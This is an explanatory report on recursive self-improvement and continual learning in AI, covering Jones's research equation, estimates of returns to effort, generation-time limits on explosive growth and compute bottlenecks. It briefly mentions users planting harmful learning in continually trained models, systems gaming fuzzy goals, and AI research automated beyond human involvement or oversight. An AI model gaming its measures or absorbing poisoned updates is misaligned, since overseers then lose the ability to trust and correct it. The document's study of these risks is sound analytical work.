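# Recursive self-improvement, continual learning and the prospect of runaway gains from AI

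## The question and the terms it depends on

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. Continual learning is a process in which an AI system gains lasting skill or knowledge from its work after release, without a new full training run. Either could make progress in AI self-reinforcing.

An AI system can do part of the work of building its successor, whereas an engine does none of the work of designing a better engine. Will the gains from AI stay roughly in proportion to the people, chips and money that developers put into it, or will they start to compound? The question was abstract for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that this changed only recently, once leading models could program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods.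 How far the process can go is disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records what experts agreed and disagreed on at a July 2025 workshop on the subject.

Runaway gains are gains that bring further gains at a rising rate. Savings at a fixed rate of interest also multiply themselves, since interest earns interest, but the rate never changes, so the growth is only exponential. For the growth to be runaway, the bank would have to keep raising the rate as the balance grew. Many of the curves in AI are exponential, which is not by itself evidence of runaway gains.

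### How developers make a model, and why it then stops learning

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that turn an input into text, code or actions by passing it through a network of many billions of numbers. These numbers, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. To train the model, the developer runs it on vast amounts of text and practice problems, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the output. The developer then tests the model and releases it for outsiders to use.

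From then on the weights normally stay fixed. A released model can still take in new information through its context window, the limited amount of text (instructions, documents, the conversation so far) that it can draw on at once. That information affects the model's answers but doesn't change its weights, so it is lost when the session ends unless someone saves notes and feeds them back in. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, described this problem in 2025. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs and became good after he showed it his own rewriting, but the next session kept none of that improvement. Automatic summaries of a session help somewhat, but Patel found that a coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

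Developers still have reasons to freeze a model's weights. A safety test before release applies only to the version tested. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel adds that almost all current techniques for making models behave well assume frozen weights, and that a model that learned from its users could learn something harmful that a malicious user had planted. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because chips run a model efficiently only when one set of weights produces many streams of text at once. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 streams, and that one person with a private set of weights might get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency. A large company with thousands of simultaneous users would not have this problem.

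AI developers use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute produces the model for release, experiment compute is used for trial runs to test research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models for customers or the developer's own staff. Automated research needs inference compute to run the AI systems doing the research and experiment compute to test their ideas. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore add AI researchers only by taking chips away from another use.

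Better training methods can reduce the need for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given capability, so it doubles when the compute required halves. In an example that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, a model takes 100 units of compute to train. A fourfold gain in efficiency lets the developer train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would have taken 400. This is why a feedback loop could conceivably run on software improvements alone.

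### Returns to effort

In economics, elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1 per cent change in an input. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and gets 0.5 per cent more results, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the staff yields only about 41 per cent more results.

Returns diminish when each step takes more work than the last. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, the second 150 and the third 225. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes two reasons for such a pattern from the economics of growth. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and get in one another's way, and they find the easy ideas first, which leaves the harder ones. With a constant staff of 100, the three doublings would take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years. But if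 each doubling of efficiency also doubled the research workforce, because the researchers were themselves AI, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven. So even with diminishing returns, progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the work each doubling requires.

Other inputs may not grow with it. A bottleneck is an input that limits total output however much the other inputs increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, uses them in its own research. It reports that once AI was writing much of the company's code, the speed of human code review became the new bottleneck.

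### Three meanings of "runaway"

People use "runaway" to describe at least three things. The first is AI capability, as in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which discusses a feedback loop that makes AI progress extremely fast. The second is economic output, when growth pays for whatever makes further growth faster. The third is one developer's lead over the rest, when being ahead makes the lead widen.

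Suppose three developers with equally good models automate their research in the same month, and the time each needs to double its algorithmic efficiency falls from a year to six months and then to three. Capability would be growing at a runaway pace, but no developer would have a lead. The economy might also barely change for some time. Anthropic says this could be true even if AI development were fully automated, because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution.

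Economic growth could run away with no advance in AI and no developer in front. If models were already good enough to run factories that build robots and more factories, the owners could reinvest the proceeds, and growth could climb from 3 per cent a year to 6 and then to 10. One developer's lead could also run away while the best available model improves at its old steady pace and the economy grows at 2 per cent a year. This could happen if one of the three developers attracts the most demanding customers and its model learns from their work, so that its lead over the other two grows from three months to six and then to twelve.

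The three can feed one another. Ord warns that faster progress widens the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If capability on some measure doubles every year, a rival six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's level. If it doubles every two months, a rival six months behind has only an eighth, and the leader may be able to do things that the rival cannot. Patel expects continual learning to make being ahead more and more advantageous, although in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he had denied that the first developer to achieve it would make runaway gains.

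AI can be superb at AI research and other work that is easy to check (narrow capabilities) but mediocre at most paid work (broad capabilities). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot work as his video editor. He thinks narrow skill will turn into broad skill, because learning methods that researchers develop for one task have so often worked on others. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he replies to, holds that the hard part of making general AI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. If Wu is right, a laboratory's progress could speed up greatly on everything it knows how to measure, but much less on what most employers want.

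### Where the two ideas come from

The first idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

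Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. It doesn't establish how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to design. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first. Good also started from a more capable machine than he needed to, since a machine far short of ultraintelligence can take over some of the work of AI research and speed up the rest. Most of the present debate is about the size and timing of successive improvements and what happens while people are still doing part of the work.

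Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who used it in 2001. Yudkowsky pictured a program that rewrites its own code and in doing so gets better at rewriting it. Laboratories today work rather differently, using models to write software, run experiments and help train a separate, newer model.

Computer scientists had worked on continual learning for decades before it became an issue in forecasting. Patel's essay of June 2025 did much to make it one. He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that language models could do little of this. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt and having them leave written notes for the next beginner, and argued that no notes, however good, would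 teach someone to play. Patel therefore disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who thought white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

For the same reason, Patel expected far more in the long run. Once models could learn on the job, copies working throughout the economy could pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it possible even if models never built their own successors. He put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn white-collar work as well as a human does.

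Reactions were divided. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the gap was serious, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful about closing it. The newsletter Interconnects replied that developers need only keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the difference was one of degree. He said models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but were improving at both.

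Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has since shortened his forecast a great deal. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because of the research route, in particular how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, and not because of a breakthrough in learning on the job.

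### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a similar definition. Its *Technical primer*, of November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI while people still set priorities and judge results, and RSI only for the case in which no human intervention is needed. Scribner (2026) also uses the strict sense in the Axios article *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, which describes RSI as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance.

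Ord uses "RSI" much more broadly. The term covers everything from cases where people do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the AI improves its own files or builds a new system. It also applies whether the gains explode, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or fizzle out. By this definition, RSI began years ago. Ord's early examples include AI finding better procedures for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of such networks, in 2022.

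Some find the broad usage inflated. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, prefers to call the present acceleration "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling". The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress, RSI and an intelligence explosion are six different things. He points to software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

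Narayanan's warning holds under any definition. The strict sense is useful for regulation because it marks a threshold at which people would no longer take part in the process. It is less useful for questions about speed, because progress could accelerate long before the last human leaves the process, and a fully automated laboratory could still run into diminishing returns. This report therefore uses "RSI" in the wide sense, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more, and "full automation" for the case that Anthropic and AISI have in mind.

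### The two loops

In the research loop, better AI does more AI research, and that research produces better AI. Ord expresses the AI labour available for this research as the compute devoted to it multiplied by how efficiently AI uses that compute, so doubling either doubles the labour. The loop can run entirely inside one company. It could in principle cause self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay fixed.

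In the deployment loop, a better model gets more use, which provides more experience to learn from, and learning from that experience makes the model better. The loop depends on outside resources because it needs customers who are willing to let the model learn from their work, and more inference compute as use grows.

Each loop has a generation time, which is how long one trip around it takes. If a research loop trains a new model on every trip, its generation time is at least as long as the training. Patel imagines a deployment loop that updates the model every day from millions of working sessions.

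Either loop can run without the other, but each could affect the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay that automated researchers might be the ones to solve continual learning. He put even odds on this happening by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated research to bring forward whatever was still missing. In the scenario, developers retrain their model on fresh workplace data every week, then every day, until the automated researchers find a more elegant method. Continual learning could also help automate AI research, because a model that learned on the job could pick up the judgement about which experiments are worth running that Anthropic says its models still lack. Greenblatt doubted that the research loop would have to wait for this. He expected AI research to be fully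 automated before models could learn from experience as efficiently as the best humans do. The loops also compete for chips, since a chip can't run experiments while it is serving customers.

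## When automated AI research would speed itself up

A research loop speeds up if each improvement adds more to the supply of AI labour than to the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Most attempts to state this condition precisely start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises an economy's productivity.

### Jones's equation

In Jones's model, technology improves at a speed that depends on how many people are working on it and how far it has already come:

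dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents represent the two kinds of diminishing returns that Ord takes from growth economics, with λ (lambda) for duplicated effort and β (beta) for ideas getting harder to find.

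With λ at 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. With λ at 0.7 they would make only 62 per cent more, since 2^0.7 is 1.62. The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71 per cent of its previous level. With these two exponents, a laboratory would need 64 per cent more researchers for each doubling of efficiency to keep the growth rate steady. Whole economies seem to behave like this. Eth and Davidson point out that the model can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

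### Letting AI supply the labour

A company can't copy its best researchers, but it can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. If AI does all the research, L is simply compute (C) multiplied by efficiency (A). Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling efficiency now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it leaves harder problems to solve, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the net effect is 1.62 × 0.71 = 1.15, so growth is 15 per cent faster after each doubling. On a fixed stock of chips, growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Extra chips raise the growth rate through the C^λ term,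 but they don't change λ − β.

The derivation assumes that people do none of the research, that the cost of running a model falls in step with the cost of training one, and that AI researchers become cheaper but not more intelligent. Because of this last assumption, Ord calls it a model of an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

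How much λ − β matters depends on how far it is from zero. Suppose that efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it every six months. The time that any small gain in A takes is the size of the gain divided by dA/dt. Adding up these times by integration, and writing s for λ − β, gives

time for n doublings = (0.5 years ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−n × s)) ÷ s

The first bracket comes to 0.721 years. For ten doublings, which make efficiency 1,024 times higher, the three cases work out as follows:

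- With s at 0.1, the time is 0.721 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = 3.6 years.
- With s at 0, the pace never changes, so the time is 10 × 0.5 = 5 years.
- With s at −0.1, the time is 0.721 × (1 − 2) ÷ (−0.1) = 7.2 years.

| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 months | 3.1 months | 3.6 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.1 | 6.2 months | 11.6 months | 7.2 years |

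Just above the threshold, the acceleration is mild. Ten doublings arrive about 17 months sooner than they would at a steady pace. Even the fading loop raises efficiency a thousandfold within eight years. Further above the threshold, the acceleration is much greater. In the earlier example where successive doublings took 100, 150 and 225 researcher-years, λ was 1 and β about 0.58. With those values, ten doublings would take about 20 months if the first again took six months.

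### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject use r for two different things. Eth and Davidson's r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation. Ord's r is the exponent on A in the equation for fully automated research, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, so either one can be used to tell whether progress will accelerate.

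The two values of r differ away from the threshold. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, Eth and Davidson's r is 1.4 and Ord's is 1.2. If λ is 0.14 and β is 0.1, Eth and Davidson's r is still 1.4 but Ord's is only 1.04. Starting from the six-month pace, ten doublings would take 2.7 years in the first case and 4.4 years in the second. The loop speeds up whenever λ/β is above 1, but how quickly it does so depends on λ − β. Putting an estimate of one r into an equation written for the other will therefore give the wrong speed.

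### Estimates of the return to research effort

λ/β is the return to research effort, the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of effort brings over the long run. It is the easier of the two quantities to estimate. In Jones's equation, growth can stay steady only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Dividing technology's growth rate by that of effort therefore gives λ/β.

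*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for making such estimates and applies them to several data sets. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which implies a return of about 0.27. More elaborate methods give between 0.25 and 0.32. If AI research had a similar return, the gains from an automated loop would slow sharply almost at once. With λ equal to 1, each doubling would take more than six times as long as the last.

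Software has improved much faster relative to the number of people working on it. Eth and Davidson collect estimates by Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and his co-authors worked. They consider the estimate for image recognition the most relevant, with a central value of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logical puzzle. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get about 4 by dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in computer science jobs and degrees, though they advise taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

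They then adjust these numbers. Techniques applied after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, and might raise the return by up to a factor of two. Software advances that let AI do entirely new things, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. This brings their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while researchers had growing computing power for experiments. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not have that help, so they lower the range to roughly 0.5 to 2.

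Outcomes differ greatly across that range. Suppose that automation has already brought the doubling time down to one month, and take λ as 1, as Eth and Davidson do in their projections. At a return of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so efficiency rises between eightfold and sixteenfold in the first year. At a return of 2, each doubling takes only 71 per cent as long as the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after 3.4 months. Gains can be large even when the return is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that at 0.7 efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing substantially.

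The adjustments, which rest on judgement, are about as large as the differences between the measured estimates. The measurements are also weak. Erdil and colleagues describe how hard it is to decide whose work counts as research effort. Research effort on chess programs could include only the few people who develop the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. A small, new group usually grows faster in percentage terms than a large, established one, so choosing the small group makes the return look lower. Leaving out an input that helped, such as faster computers, makes the return look higher.

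A second problem is that steady growth makes the two exponents hard to estimate separately. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose so nearly in parallel that 67 years of observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the research effort they counted had no effect on productivity. They can still estimate the ratio if they assume research has an effect, but the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish the loop that takes 2.7 years over ten doublings from the one that takes 4.4.

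AI researchers might also face different returns from people. A million copies of one model might duplicate one another's work more than a million people would, because they would tend to have the same ideas. But they might coordinate better, since each could read everything the others had written. Data on human researchers can't show which effect would be larger.

The most recent survey of the question, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), leans towards acceleration. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. It cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the return in three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would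 rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Such a result depends heavily on the starting pace. With λ at 1 and an initial doubling time of six months, a tenfold rise in pace in 18 months requires a return of about 1.8, near the top of the range. If full automation had already cut the doubling time to two months, a return of 1.2 would be enough. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the doubling time soon after full automation would be a month or two. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited and the models stylised. A shortage of compute for experiments could also lower the return just when further acceleration depended on it staying high.

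### When people still do part of the work

The condition that λ must exceed β applies when AI does all the research and every gain in efficiency turns into an equal percentage gain in AI labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop both assumptions. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

return to research effort × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

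Each of the three responses is an elasticity, and for a small gain in efficiency, their product gives the size of the next gain relative to the first. Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, and this raises the capability of its models by 10 per cent on some scale. The better models add 5 per cent to the laboratory's total research effort, counting both people and AI. If the return to research effort is 1.5, the extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 7.5 per cent. The next two rounds add about 5.6 and 4.2 per cent, and the gains from all rounds, including the original 10 per cent, total about 40 per cent. The product of the three elasticities is 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the loop enlarges the original gain but does not sustain itself. If the better models had added 8 per cent to research effort, the product would be 1.2 and each round would add more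 than the one before.

The derivation takes only a few steps. Efficiency grows at an accelerating percentage rate if a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1 per cent. In Jones's notation, a 1 per cent rise in A changes dA/dt directly by (1 − β) per cent. It also changes it indirectly, by making AI more capable and so increasing research effort, and the size of this effect is λ times the two responses. Acceleration therefore requires that

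(1 − β) + λ × (effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to efficiency) > 1

Subtracting (1 − β) from both sides and dividing by β gives the condition that λ/β times the product of the two responses must exceed 1. When AI does all the research and efficiency turns one for one into labour, that product is 1, so the condition reduces to λ/β > 1, or λ > β.

A laboratory with a return of 3 could therefore pass the threshold while people still did much of the work, but a fully automated laboratory with a return of 0.7 would never pass it. A laboratory could also pass it because each new model took over more of the research than the last, even if ideas stayed just as hard to find.

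Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort by combining human labour, inference compute and experiment compute, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. The weights are reasonable if laboratories spend their money well, because a laboratory that got more from an extra dollar of chips than from an extra dollar of salaries would shift its budget towards chips. If experiment compute has grown faster than the workforce, estimates of the return to research effort that count only people attribute some of the gains from extra chips to the researchers.

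How much research effort rises with capability is the hardest of the three factors to measure. Engineers may say in a survey that they feel twice as productive with AI, but the condition depends on how much total research effort rises with each further improvement in the models. Capability also has no natural unit, though the choice of unit does not affect the final result, because a change of unit that halved one of the two responses would double the other. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the present loop is below the threshold but getting stronger. They also add loops in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data.

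AI research could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose half of the compute needed to train a model goes to a step that AI is good at improving and half to a step it can't improve. Progress on the first step might accelerate for a while, but even if that step eventually needed no compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. Acceleration could also stay confined to narrow capabilities, since the loop only requires AI to become better at finding algorithms.

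Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reached a similar threshold by treating AI progress rather like an epidemic. A disease spreads if its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. Burtsev's equivalent measures how much one gain in research capability contributes to later gains, compared with how much harder it makes further progress. In his basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change this number. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

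Burtsev also shows that several laboratories together could pass the threshold when none would alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's work, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A regulator who examined each company's internal loop separately would correctly conclude that neither could accelerate by itself, but would miss that the two could accelerate together.

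### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter cycles

When λ exceeds β in the equation for automated research, growth accelerates so fast that efficiency becomes infinite by a definite date. In the example with λ − β at 0.1, ten doublings take 3.6 years and twenty take 5.4, but no number of doublings takes more than 7.2. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line at 7.2 years, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting reality before then.

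Ord objects that the equation treats a gain in efficiency as adding to research labour instantly. In a laboratory, AI researchers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before that model can start work. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, determines whether an asymptote is possible.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computing speeds double every two years and that AI takes over the research behind the doublings. After the first two years the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

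Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because making and installing new hardware takes at least that long. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, so speeds are 16 times higher after 3 years and 9 months. From then on, every doubling takes three months. At the four-year mark, when speeds would have become infinite without this limit, they are 32 times higher than at the start. A year later they are 512 times higher, and a year after that 8,192 times. Speeds still rise sixteenfold every year, but the growth is now exponential.

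Larger improvements could not bring the asymptote back. Suppose each three-month cycle brings a bigger gain than the last, first doubling the level, then multiplying it by 4, 8 and 16 in turn. After one year the level is 1,024 times higher, and after two years about 69 billion times. This is far faster than exponential growth, yet the level is finite on every date, because only a finite number of cycles have happened and each has added a finite amount.

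Ord generalises this into a theorem. When a loop advances in separate steps, growth reaches infinity by a definite date only if two conditions hold. The step times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Step times can keep shrinking and still fail the first condition. If the nth step takes 1/n as long as the first (a half, a third, a quarter and so on), the total time grows without limit, so growth does not reach infinity by any date, even if each gain is astronomically larger than the last. If the times shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, growth does reach infinity by a definite date, even when the gains get smaller (1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on).

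Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall towards zero in practice. Some loops can take seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed model. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

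Eth and Davidson were more optimistic about shortening the cycle. A laboratory that made training 30 times more efficient could use part of the gain to cut each run to a third of its length and the rest to improve the model tenfold. Repeating this would bring training times ever closer to zero. Ord agrees that such reductions could be large, but he expects every process to have a minimum duration that further improvements can't reduce.

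Burtsev's model supports him on this point. If improvements take a fixed time to produce a better AI researcher, each cycle can multiply an initial gain by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the gain can grow at most about fivefold in a year, however much a laboratory spends on research. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number would raise that limit.

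### Very fast growth without an asymptote

Ord's theorem matters more for some definitions of an intelligence explosion than for others. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time, which would require the generation time to shrink to zero. Chan and colleagues use it for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This could still happen with a minimum generation time, as the 8,192-fold rise in the revised version of Solomonoff's example illustrates.

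Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at roughly today's rate. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, the improvements run out and capability levels off. This last phase might begin far below any theoretical limit on intelligence, for example because the AI lacks data on some subjects or because neural networks are not the best possible design.

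Even without an asymptote, growth could be too fast for laboratories or governments to keep up with. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would deliver a decade of progress every year.

A rising growth rate does not always lead to an asymptote, although it does in the simple equation. Suppose that some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after that, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value, but it would never become infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times change later. A return above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know whether the return was rising or falling and how much shorter generation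 times could get.

The choice of measure can also create an asymptote when nothing dramatic is happening. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time between failures. If an AI system's success rate on one kind of task rises to 100 per cent, the time between failures becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Ord sees the same problem with this measure, because a model with an infinite time horizon might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work. He suggests that governments could instead require leading developers to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable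 answers.

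## What could slow or stop the research loop

An AI company that had handed all its research to AI would still need chips to test new ideas. The simplest condition for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that doubling the AI workforce doubles research effort. If twice as many AI researchers share the same chips, effort may rise by much less, and a loop that meets this condition may still slow down.

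### Chips for experiments

How much a fixed stock of chips would hold back the loop depends on whether researchers and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. For instance, researchers short of compute might choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Complements are of little use without each other, like lorries and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

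A standard formula combines labour (L) and compute (K) into research effort (F). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

and when σ is exactly 1 it becomes the square root of K × L. If K stays at 1 and L grows from 1, research effort rises as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
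| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

In the last row, no number of AI researchers could more than double the research effort. Any σ below 1 sets a similar limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1, an explosion on fixed chips would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. They consider this fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

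To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their spending between people and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If a company can easily replace one input with another, it buys far more of whichever gets cheaper. Compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute. This gave a first estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

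The second estimate assumes that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more compute, and its cost rose faster than researchers' pay. Under this assumption, the same spending records give a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

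The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs under study. The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side, when they calculated compute prices differently.

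*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) works through the intermediate case, in which σ is 1. More AI labour always helps here, but the benefit shrinks as compute's share of the research budget grows. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, and after some adjustments Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at two-thirds. If the number of chips were fixed, only a third of the return to research effort would remain, so their central estimates of that return would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop would fade.

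AI researchers expect less trouble from a shortage of compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, cites interviews in which researchers thought they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies an elasticity of about 0.22, compared with the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill infer from budgets. The return would then be between about 0.9 and 1.5, a range that includes the threshold. But the interviewees were imagining a tenfold cut, and an automated laboratory might have hundreds of times less compute per researcher than today's laboratories.

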